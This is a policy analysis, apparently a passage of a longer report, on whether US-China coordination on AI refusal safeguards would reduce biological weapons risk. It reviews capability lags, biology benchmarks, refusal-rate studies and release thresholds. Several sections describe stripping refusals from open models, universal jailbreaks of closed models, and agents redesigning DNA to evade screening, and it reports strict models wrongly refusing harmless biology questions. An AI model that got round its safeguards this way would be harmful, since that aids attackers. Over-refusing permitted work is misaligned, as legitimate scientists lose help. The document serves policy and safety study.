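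Kristy Loke, who researches China's AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper want the two countries to coordinate before a serious incident occurs. In The Wire China, they argue that both governments want open models to flourish, and that such an incident would provoke a public backlash against those models in both countries. They think the time to set norms is limited, because rules that each country makes alone will become harder to reconcile. They propose a technical working group that could eventually lead to shared standards for high-risk open models and perhaps to agreed red lines.

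Loke and Casper also argue that anyone can download an open model and test whether it meets a standard, so neither country would have to take the other's word for it. In the experiments, letting players see each other's choices helped, and published weights provide that visibility almost automatically. A closed Chinese model would be harder to check. The same test would also show how easily somebody can remove the refusals, so a standard that covered only the unmodified model would soon look inadequate.

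In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) provide some laboratory evidence that a few committed parties can set a norm. Their players could leave or merge groups, and larger groups could earn more. Some players formed small groups that expected maximum effort and didn't panic when effort briefly dipped, and players who at first doubted these groups came to follow the norm. But the players had a material reason to join, and a Chinese developer would need one too, such as access to foreign customers who insist on tested models.

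*Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith's brief for the foreign policy institute Pacific Forum, calls for standardised norms on the biological risks of open models, but neither of its two concrete proposals depends on models refusing requests. One is to expand American intelligence work on biological threats, with some exchange of information with China. The other is to set standards for screening what commercial and research laboratories produce. In effect, Goldsmith sides with those who would put the effort into controls outside the model.

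MacCarthy and Schonander argue in their Brookings article that US and Chinese officials and technical experts should exchange methods regularly, without aiming for a treaty "or even shared norms". Each side would be free to adopt what it finds useful, and neither would make its own safeguards conditional on the other's. Any common position would resemble the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already believed this, so it could benefit from saying so without having to trust the other.

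MacCarthy and Schonander think two more ambitious plans are premature. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the governments could define red lines in several areas, including biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see any pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its industry.

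If they are right about what is politically possible, the US and China could not reach the agreement on refusals that sceptics attack. The coordination that is still possible would take little effort, so it would not need to achieve much to be worthwhile. An exchange of testing methods could be worth having if it led one large Chinese developer to fix an obvious gap in its safeguards before its next release.

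### Protecting what open models can't yet do

Loke and Casper say that open models have consistently trailed the closed frontier by a few months. During those months, the newest capabilities are available only through services that someone controls, and safeguards on those services can restrict access while governments and others prepare. By the time an open model catches up, the closed models have usually advanced further, so there may always be some capability that only their safeguards restrict.

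So far, this argument supports American safeguards rather than coordination with China. OpenAI and Anthropic can guard their own services without China's cooperation. Coordination becomes useful if a Chinese company follows Alibaba in withholding weights and its closed model is more capable than any open one. If that model had weak refusals, an attacker could use it to get the help that American services withhold, without downloading or altering anything.

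Singer expects Chinese models to match today's best American ones soon, and wants talks on testing for extreme risks to begin before then. Those talks could do a lot to make a closed Chinese model safer, because its developer could use the tools that Knight and Singer consider safe to share. Most of this protection would be lost if the developer later published the weights, so an agreement would be worth more if it also covered the conditions for release.

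### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how these arguments fit together. All the numbers are invented. They describe the chance that an attacker succeeds:

- Without AI, the chance is 4 per cent.
- With the best open model and no refusals, it is 8 per cent.
- With the best closed model and no refusals, it is 10 per cent.
- Refusals cut the open model's figure by 30 per cent and the closed model's by 95 per cent.
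- A quarter of attackers can strip the refusals from the open model.

Each attacker takes whichever route offers the best chance. Those who can strip the open model get 8 per cent. The others can use it with its refusals in place (8 × 0.7 = 5.6 per cent), use the closed model (10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent), or do without AI (4 per cent). They choose the open model. The average risk is:

0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 5.6 = 6.2 per cent

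Now suppose coordination strengthens the Chinese developer's refusals enough to cut the open model's figure by 80 per cent, to 1.6 per cent. Attackers who can't strip the refusals then do better without AI, at 4 per cent. The quarter who can strip them stay at 8 per cent, so the average becomes 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.0 per cent. Coordination removes about a fifth of the risk.

If the United States drops its safeguards instead, everybody uses the closed model and the risk is 10 per cent. The sceptics' case appears when the share of attackers who can strip the open model goes up to all of them:

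| | A quarter can strip the open model | Everyone can strip it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards as they are | 6.2% | 8% |
| Coordination strengthens the open model's refusals | 5.0% | 8% |
| The US drops its safeguards | 10% | 10% |

Coordination changes nothing in the right-hand column, but American safeguards still prevent a rise from 8 to 10 per cent. They become useless only if the open model is also as capable as the closed one, because removing its safeguards then gives every attacker the same percentage, whether 10 or 8, as an unguarded closed model would.

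A closed Chinese model would change the right-hand column. If it matched the American model at 10 per cent, but its refusals cut that figure by only a tenth, every attacker could get 9 per cent without stripping anything. If coordination then brought its safeguards up to the American level, the risk would fall back to 8 per cent, even though everyone could still strip the open model.

But a third country could take away much of the gain. If a developer outside the agreement published a slightly weaker open model, worth 7 per cent without refusals and 4.9 per cent with them, attackers who can't strip a model of its refusals would switch to it after the United States and China coordinated. The average would then fall only to about 5.7 per cent instead of 5.0. If the outside model were as good as the Chinese one and refused as little, the gain would vanish.

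In the example, refusals reduce the whole chance of success for somebody who relies on the model. If they reduced only the uplift, so that an attacker never did worse than without AI, the risk would start at 7.1 per cent and coordination would lower it to 5.6 per cent, a slightly larger reduction than in the example. The assumption that all attackers have the same skills matters more. People who can alter a model may also be better funded or better at biology, in which case they would account for more than a quarter of the danger and coordination would remove a smaller share of it.

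The value of American safeguards depends heavily on the gap between the closed and open models when neither refuses. The value of coordination depends on how many dangerous people can strip a model's refusals, and on how much refusals hinder those who can't. In this example, each additional tenth of attackers who can strip the open model reduces the gain from coordination by 0.16 percentage points. The gain also depends, up to a point, on how far Chinese developers would strengthen their refusals. A cut of 50 per cent would already make the open model no more useful than working without AI, so a cut of 80 per cent would add nothing.

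The share of attackers who can strip a model's safeguards might also change. If more durable safeguards reduced it from a quarter to a twentieth, the risk would fall from 6.2 to 5.7 per cent without coordination and from 5.0 to 4.2 per cent with it. Coordination would then reduce the risk by about 1.5 percentage points instead of 1.2, because more attackers would face the refusals the two countries had agreed on.

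## How far closed models lead in biology and what the lead protects

Safeguards on a closed model can keep a biological capability from attackers only while open models lack it. In the sceptics' notation, C (the help an attacker would get from the best closed model without safeguards) must be larger than O (the help available from the best open model with its refusals removed). Most published estimates of that gap measure general ability, and far fewer results concern biology.

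### The lag on general tests

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It based this on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot published it in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6, scored 158.2. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so open models don't seem to have been gaining ground on this index.

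The US government's testers find longer lags. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek's own tests had suggested two months. V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report, including two whose questions are not public. In its July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model at its release in June and rated it about equal to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025.

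Open models generally seem to trail closed ones by more on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on both and concludes that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and that poor hosting may make those models look weaker than they are.

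The number of months also depends on what counts as catching up, and the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) calls Epoch's definition generous. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. An attacker choosing between models would care much more about that nine-point gap than about which older model GLM-5.2 had matched.

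The lag also varies by subject. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven for a test of reasoning about flat-pack furniture. The lag in biology could be longer or shorter than four months, and only biology tests can measure it.

### Biology tests of current models

Government testers have published little that helps measure closed models' lead in biology, and none of the three assessments described here gives a score for biological ability. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI examined Kimi K3 together in July 2026, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on hacking, and a model can be good at virology even if it is poor at hacking. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on natural science without a separate biology test. It asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology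 questions, but measured how often and in how much detail the model answered, without checking whether the answers were right.

The most recent figures for open models come from Reflection AI, an American competitor with an open model of its own. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for 13 models on tests from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind BioTIER. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. On the 107 questions without images, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 per cent, DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 per cent and Kimi K3 50.5 per cent. Human experts scored 21.1 per cent. When the test first appeared, the best model was OpenAI's closed o3, with 43.8 per cent, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology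 skills*. SecureBio has since revised the questions, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, but the open models of 2026 are probably better at these problems than o3 was.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models working as agents can use software tools for computer-based biology that once needed an experienced biologist. One task is to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a manufacturer could make and a laboratory could join. GLM-5.2 succeeded in every attempt that Reflection AI scored. On another task, redesigning a sequence so that screening software fails to recognise it, Kimi K3 scored highest, at 46.2 per cent. Each task used only ten sequences and nobody made any DNA, so the results show little beyond ability at the computer.

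Reflection tested no closed models. The nearest comparison is SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, shortly before its release and with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. Several of SecureBio's tests appear in both sets of results. On the virology test, GPT-5.5's score of 52 per cent covers the questions with images as well, so it can't be set beside Kimi K3's. Three other written tests allow a rough comparison:

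| Test | Score that beats the typical expert | GPT-5.5 before release | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine molecular biology | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Rare, world-class expertise | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

Kimi K3 came out in July, three months after GPT-5.5. It scored slightly higher on routine laboratory knowledge and slightly lower on the two harder subjects. Differences of a few points mean little, because Reflection used a newer version of the pathogen questions and had three open models grade the answers on rare expertise. Still, the table suggests that Kimi K3, an open model, was roughly as good at answering biology questions as GPT-5.5, a closed one.

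GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, did better than GPT-5.5 on rare expertise, scoring 63.2 per cent on the questions it answered. Counting the roughly 16 per cent it refused as failures lowers its score to about 53 per cent, still ahead of Kimi K3 seven months later. The lead in this kind of knowledge therefore looks longer than Epoch's general figure of four months, if the difference in marking didn't distort the result.

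The table also leaves out the newest closed models, including Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Open models may look best on questions with short answers. On a general test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent in CAISI's testing, within about four points of every American model tested. On a private test that involves rewriting whole programs in another language, it scored 41.7 per cent, compared with 80.1 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If biology is similar, closed models could have a large lead in carrying out long projects, which exam questions would not measure. The agent tests of GPT-5.5 don't help much to settle this, because the model fully or partly refused 23 per cent of the attempts at evading screening, and refused even more often on a set of protein-design tasks.

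SecureBio could probably settle some of this. It calculates the Bio Capabilities Index on its new public dashboard in the same way as Epoch's general index, with identical settings for every model. The method that produced the four-month figure could therefore produce one for biology, though SecureBio's announcement of the dashboard doesn't give one. The gap may also grow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, predicts in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that shortages of biological data will widen the divide between open and proprietary systems.

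### Why similar scores may not mean similar danger

The sceptics assume that open Chinese models are nearly as capable as closed American ones. Their conclusion follows only if both kinds of model also give an attacker a similar amount of help beyond what the attacker's other resources provide, which exam scores don't measure. If the attacker's main difficulty is keeping cells alive, two models with very different scores might both give no extra help. Small differences in reliability can also matter a great deal. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and one wrong piece of advice ruins it. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time at each step gets the attacker through all 20 about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰), while one that is right 95 per cent of the time does so about 36 per cent of the time. The difference shrinks if the attacker can notice a mistake and try again, which somebody with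 laboratory training is more likely to manage.

Uplift depends on the person as well as the model. The biologists who questioned GPT-5.5 for SecureBio thought that its high-level answers on risky subjects would probably make it less useful to novices, but that it might still help experienced people decide where to direct their research. In one conversation, given a research aim and a set of samples, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a study the scientists had done but not published.

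SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls it an open question how test performance translates into real-world risk, and a small experiment by Reflection AI shows that the connection can be weak. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Kimi K3 and ten using Beam, and an expert marked the plans. Both models scored well above the experts on the exam about dangerous pathogens, but eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 and nine of the ten using Beam scored zero on their plans.

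Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the experiment can't support that conclusion. Every participant used a model, so there was no comparison group for measuring uplift. In addition, one person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total. That score may reflect luck or an unusually able participant, but an attack needs only one person to succeed, so it could matter more than the median score of zero.

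### Novices in a real laboratory

It is easier to test whether AI models help people write a plan than whether they help people carry it out. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Of those with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

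In a trial of that size, those percentages come to about four people in one group and five in the other. Even if twice as many people had succeeded with models as without, the difference would not have been statistically significant. So the trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one. It also tested novices, so it doesn't show how much models help trained biologists.

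The models are also out of date. OpenAI's o3, among the strongest models available in mid-2025, scored 147.3 on Epoch AI's general index, below Kimi K2.6's 151.6. Anyone can now download a model more capable than the leading closed models of that period, so the result is a weak guide even to what today's open models can do.

One explanation for the low success rates is that the work requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as recognising that a cell culture is about to fail. NTI still describes the gap between what AI can compute and what people can do at a laboratory bench as a significant constraint. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, think safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried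 out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and argue that much of what such a project needs can be explained in words. They also asked three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and report that all three gave accurate guidance.

Brent and McKelvey judged what the models wrote, without having anyone follow the instructions in a lab. The trial had volunteers work in a lab, but they lacked the motive, and perhaps the patience, of someone planning an attack. A person who will work alone for a year might get much more from the same advice.

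If Brent and McKelvey are right, the sceptics have a stronger case on existing weapons. One of the three models they tested was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights have been public since 2024, so closed models' safeguards would be restricting advice that is already available elsewhere. If tacit knowledge is instead a serious barrier, the models best at sustained troubleshooting have the advantage, and closed models may still have a useful lead in that.

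### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons help separate these cases. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help with known weapons, and CB-2 if it can do so with novel ones. Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached but says CB-2 has not been. OpenAI's "High" level for biology is close to CB-1, since it covers models that meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in the summer of 2025.

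At that time, open models appeared to be below OpenAI's High threshold. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the model as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could. They trained it to stop refusing, and then to solve biology problems with a web browser. The altered model beat o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point. It was generally more capable than DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but by small margins. Wallace and colleagues did not give those three models the same extra training, so they say their comparison underestimates what an attacker could get from the Chinese models.

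Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese institute, tested 18 open and closed models and could not rule out that most of them were in the "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2025). Under the framework, developers should strengthen safeguards and control deployment for models in the yellow zone. Ordinary monitoring is enough for models in the green zone, while developers should suspend development or release of those in the red zone.

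More than a year has passed since then. Even with CAISI's longer lag of eight months, open models would have caught up by the spring of 2026 with the first product OpenAI treated as High. That lag is for general capability rather than biology, but the virology scores support the same conclusion. Open models have therefore probably reached CB-1, or come very close to it, if Anthropic and OpenAI set the threshold correctly. Developers can also treat a threshold as reached because they cannot rule it out, so passing it doesn't prove that a model would enable an attack.

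C and O therefore need separate values for each kind of help. For known weapons, O may now be close to C, in which case safeguards on closed models would mainly stop people who can't or won't use an open one. For novel weapons, neither figure has crossed Anthropic's line. When a closed model does cross it, C will be well above O, and only that model's safeguards will matter until an open model crosses it too. The sceptics could therefore be right about known weapons but wrong about novel ones.

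If no model has reached CB-2, however, supporters can't argue that the lead already protects capabilities beyond that threshold. Today it protects capabilities between the thresholds, such as the expert-level performance on complex tasks that Anthropic claims for Fable 5. That performance could matter a lot to a capable group, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which sells the model.

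### What defenders could do in four months

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone. She doubts that restrictions can keep an AI capability scarce for long, and thinks society should use that time to prepare for when anyone can have it.

Four months is enough time for some preparations. Anthropic changed its biology filters substantially within weeks of launching Fable 5. DNA manufacturers that already screen orders could add newly worrying sequences to their databases or check unfamiliar customers more carefully. Testers could find out which steps of an attack the new model makes easier and tell the health agencies that would have to respond.

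Legislation takes longer than the buffer lasts. On 4 February 2026, Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced a bill to make DNA screening mandatory. NTI considers it the most significant policy development of the period, but it was still not law four months later. Developing a new vaccine or equipping hospitals for an unfamiliar disease would also take longer than the buffer.

The value of extra time depends on how long defenders need to prepare. If they need T months and open models catch up after B months, the public is exposed for T − B months, or not at all if B is larger. For example, if preparation takes twelve months and the lag is four, the public is exposed for eight months. If developers agreed to hold back the weights of the relevant models for another six months, that would fall to two. But if the only useful preparation took three months, the existing lag would already be enough,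 and a further delay would keep the weights from honest users without making anyone safer.

The buffer helps defenders only if they know when a closed model gains a dangerous capability. A government that first learns of the capability from an open release has had no time to prepare. Developers could give defenders more time by warning them before a release, since outside testers sometimes see a model early. SecureBio had finished testing its versions of GPT-5.5 two weeks before the public could use the model, and OpenAI must have known about its abilities even earlier. Secrecy can also reduce the time defenders have to prepare. NTI points out that limiting access to a model may prevent some misuse but also makes its capabilities harder for others to see.

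### Distillation and the limits of delay

In distillation, a developer puts a huge number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This is usually much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. If Chinese developers can do this with each new American model, closed models' lead could shrink to the time it takes to collect the answers and train on them.

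The objection is serious for general ability, but it may be weaker for subjects covered by safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why K3 does so badly at exploiting software flaws, where it scored 32.2 per cent against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. One possible reason is that a developer copying a closed model can learn only from the answers it receives. If the closed model refuses to write exploits, the copy has few examples to learn from and ends up weaker in that subject than in others.

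The same might happen in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, so a developer collecting answers from the public version would have got very little of its best biological work. The filters would then protect the lead as well as stop individual attackers. But a model that learns to reason well from answers on mathematics and programming could apply that ability to biology textbooks. Looser filters also let through much ordinary biology. The scores in the table give little sign that safeguards have held Kimi K3 back on routine molecular biology, though they may have limited it on rarer knowledge.

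If a Chinese developer kept its best model closed but guarded it poorly, other developers could use it as the source instead. This gives the United States another reason to care about filters on closed Chinese services.

Sceptics can rightly point out that a four-month lead is not a permanent barrier, because an attacker can wait for the open model. But some attackers will give up, get caught or make a mistake while they wait. If defenders use the time well, an attack that would have worked in January may fail in May. Without screening laws or better detection of outbreaks, though, four more months would mostly postpone the same risk.

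As long as closed models keep advancing, each new capability is protected for a few months before open models match it, but defenders who need a year to respond to each one will be late every time.

### Agreeing release conditions before the next threshold

American companies cannot control when a Chinese developer publishes a model with a newly dangerous capability, however well they guard that capability in their own models. Coordination could therefore help most if the two countries agree on what a developer must show before publishing such a model's weights, and do so before the best open models get near CB-2.

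Developers tend to judge a release by comparing it with what is already public. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because it would not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open models, and OpenAI used similar reasoning for gpt-oss. This is sensible for a single company, since people would still have had Kimi K3 if Reflection AI had withheld Beam. But if every developer follows this rule, open models can pass any risk threshold through a series of releases that each add only a little risk.

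A fixed threshold would prevent that, because it doesn't move when competitors publish something new. But it is hard for one company to adopt alone. A developer that stopped at the threshold while its rivals passed it would lose customers without making anyone safer, which is the weakest-link problem again. If all the developers near the frontier stopped at the same threshold, each would lose much less.

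The line would have to apply to American open models too. On the test about dangerous human pathogens, Beam came first with 61 per cent, followed by GLM-5.2 with 60.7 and Kimi K3 with 60. If Washington asked Beijing to hold back Chinese weights while American companies published models just as good at biology, it would be asking for a commercial advantage. The attacker would download an American model such as Beam instead.

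Testers already have a rough way to check whether a model is below the line. They could remove its refusals and train it to be as dangerous as possible before measuring its abilities, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. That work assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, which a leading developer could afford to match. The idea of a fixed limit also has support in China, where Shanghai AI Lab's framework includes a red zone in which developers should suspend deployment. But the framework is a research laboratory's proposal, and the two sides would still have to agree on what counts as significant help with a novel weapon. That may be harder than agreeing on what counts for known weapons, because testers would have no described attack to compare with the model's advice.

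Negotiators would also have to work quickly. By the general estimates, an open model might reach CB-2 only four to eight months after a closed one, and distillation could shorten that. If negotiators waited for the first closed model to reach CB-2, they would probably finish too late. Before anyone has published an open model at that level, an agreement would not require any company to withdraw a product or lose existing customers. After the first such release, the conditions could apply only to later models.

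## What a refusal costs an attacker who can use another model

The sceptics assume that a refused attacker loses almost nothing by turning to another model. They could be wrong because the other model might also refuse, or because using it might take money, skill or time that the attacker doesn't have. SecureBio has measured refusals fairly well, but there is much less evidence about the second possibility.

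### Fifty-two models and the same questions

For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 542 questions to 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions by hand. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks. Of these, 249 concern the narrow band of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 149 concern dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues would open to vetted scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are deliberately close to questions a model should refuse.

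Each model got each question ten times. Three small models then voted on whether each response contained the substance of what the user wanted. A full answer still counted as an answer if it came with a warning. Polite generalities counted as refusals. So did responses blocked by the developer's filter, which means the scores for closed models describe the whole service, including the filter.

The most cautious model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4 per cent of the dangerous requests, and the least cautious refused 5.6 per cent. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half. The larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models had the highest refusal rate among them, at 47.1 per cent. These scores are all for unaltered models.

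Low scores weren't limited to Chinese models. One generation of models from two large American developers refused about 9 to 26 per cent of the time, and the next refused about 45 to 73 per cent. This is some evidence that a developer can improve quickly once it decides to.

An attacker cares less about any single score than about what the available models will answer between them. To work this out, Marshall and colleagues treated a model as refusing a question if it declined at least seven times out of ten:

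| Models the attacker can use | Dangerous requests answered, out of 398 |
|---|---|
| The strictest of four leading closed models | about 5% |
| All four of those closed models | about 60% |
| The least guarded of the 52 models | 379 (95.2%) |
| The least guarded and five others | 388 (97.5%) |
| All 52 | 388 (97.5%) |

### Coordination with and without the open developers

The four closed models came from the American companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered only questions that at least one of the other three also answered, and one of those three answered more than half of the list by itself. If all four refused as often as Opus 4.8, the share of the list that at least one of them answered would fall from 60 per cent to between about 5 per cent, if they all answered the same questions, and 20 per cent, if they each answered different ones.

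The four companies could do this without China's agreement. It would also help with diplomacy, since Washington can hardly ask Moonshot or Z.ai to meet a minimum that most leading US developers miss.

But an attacker who can also use the least guarded model gets 379 answers whatever those four companies do. By this count, coordination among closed developers alone achieves nothing. It could still stop attackers from using closed models for whatever those models do better than open ones, but the count doesn't measure this benefit because a poor answer scores the same as an excellent one.

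Including the open developers could reduce the number of answers an attacker gets, but more than one of them would have to take part. Five extra models gave the attacker only nine more answers, so an attacker who has found one permissive model has little reason to keep looking. But several other models were nearly as permissive, so making the most permissive one refuse more would just move attackers to the next. One developer from outside the United States and China had models that refused only about a tenth of the requests, so roughly nine in ten would still have been answered even if every American and Chinese model had refused everything.

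How much this matters depends on how useful those answers are. Marshall and colleagues argue that once all frontier models reliably refuse a category of request, an attacker gains nothing by trying another one. Limiting the claim to frontier models makes it much easier to defend, because weak models can keep answering without helping anyone much. But nobody can withdraw the permissive open models of 2026, so a common minimum standard could restrict access only to abilities that later models have and these lack.

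Shared rules can also spread mistakes, because developers who copy each other's rules copy any gaps in them. One topic, unnamed in the study, accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the requests that the four strictest models answered but should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every question about it.

This may also be one of the easiest problems to solve through coordination. SecureBio offers developers the test to use before release, so it could privately tell companies in both countries about the topic. Each company could then fix its own model without seeing anyone else's filters, and neither government would have to publish a list of forbidden requests.

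### What strict refusals cost biologists

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless questions. The strictest models answered far fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7 per cent, and Anthropic's other strict models answered between 86 and 89 per cent.

These averages don't show that wrongful refusals affect some users more than others. The wrongly refused questions were mostly in the borderline themes, which contain 60 of the 144 harmless questions. Sonnet 4.6 failed on about 34 questions. If all of them were in those themes, the model refused more than half of the harmless questions there. Someone who develops tests for viruses would run into these refusals every day, while a student asking about plant cells rarely would.

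A model with a perfect score would refuse all 149 dual-use questions, including many about things virologists do at work. The harmless set doesn't measure this drawback. Marshall and colleagues would let models answer verified scientists, but they admit that people can share credentials and that an identity check doesn't reveal someone's intentions.

The trade-off between refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones is steeper at some refusal rates than at others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5 per cent of the dangerous requests to 73.5 per cent within weeks, and its score on harmless questions moved by no more than about two points. In its first result, xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 80.2 per cent of dangerous requests and answered more than 95 per cent of harmless ones, which also suggests that a developer can refuse around 80 per cent of dangerous requests with little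 loss of harmless answers. The loss seems to be greater over the last 15 points.

Part of the burden of refusals comes from models refusing explanations as well as instructions. Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions more often than other developers' models did. A common minimum that required models to refuse only practical help would avoid much of this burden.

Nearly all the other models answer harmless questions, so a biologist who is refused by one model and is free to switch may lose only an afternoon. Companies might still resist a broad rule, because they lose a customer each time someone switches.

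### Scores that change within weeks

Marshall and colleagues found Gemini's improvement when they retested four leading closed models on 2 July. Gemini had gained 28 points, two others had lost 15 and 12 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 had stayed at about 95 per cent. A filter in Google's service produced nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July and none in the first test.

A closed developer can thus greatly strengthen or weaken its safeguards without releasing a new model. If an agreement certified each model only once, at launch, the certification might be out of date by the following month. Inspectors would have to keep testing, probably without warning. An unaltered open-weight model is easier to check because its refusals are fixed when its developer publishes it, although a company that hosts it can add its own filters.

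BioTIER's scores also have limits as a guide for an agreement. The test uses single questions, with no follow-up or attempt to get around a refusal, so a high score may overstate how safe a model is. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many subjects, in two closed American models. BioTIER also covered only one language, and a joint American and Chinese test would need to cover more.

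The scores could also err in the other direction, because nobody checked whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gives bad advice scores the same as one that gives good advice, even though the bad advice might slow an attacker down. Marshall and colleagues therefore describe their scores as an upper bound on access to information, and say they don't measure real-world uplift.

### Refusing less and being more dangerous

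*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Peking University, examined the quality of what models produce when they don't refuse. It gave 32 models 631 design tasks in one dangerous area of biology and used software to estimate whether each output was biologically plausible and potentially harmful. It measured risk as the share of tasks for which a model both complied and produced something that passed every check.

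Across the 32 models, the refusal rate had almost no correlation with that share (−0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). Ten models refused nothing, and their shares ranged from zero to 24.4 per cent because the less capable ones mostly produced gibberish. One model refused 42.3 per cent of the tasks but had a share of 24.1 per cent, about the same as a model that never refused.

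Very strict refusals did make a difference. All five models that refused more than 90 per cent of the tasks had a share of 1.1 per cent or less. These figures come from software predictions. Nobody made or tested any of the designs, so the figures can't establish that any of them would work.

The results favour an agreement that requires models to refuse a narrow set of requests almost every time over one that requires them to refuse a broad set half the time. If the agreement required only a 40 per cent refusal rate, a developer could improve a model's ability in biology, and so make it more dangerous, without breaking the rule.

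### Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2

Chinese models differ from one another, and the same model can look quite different from one test to another. On BioTIER, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused fewer than 30 per cent of the dangerous requests, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused 33.4 per cent. Kimi K2.5 also refused a few per cent of the harmless questions, more than most models did, so better-targeted refusals would improve both of its rates.

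CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers in July. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Z.ai, the developer, had evidently put some work into the model's refusals.

According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. The three findings don't necessarily conflict. BioTIER and CAISI asked questions, whereas SaferAI set tasks, and a model may refuse to answer a question but still carry out a task. CAISI saw this happen in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit.

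A common test would therefore have to include longer pieces of work. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) built a test along these lines for AI agents in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*. It mixes 61 routine research tasks with 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard, and scores the agent on whether it tells the two apart.

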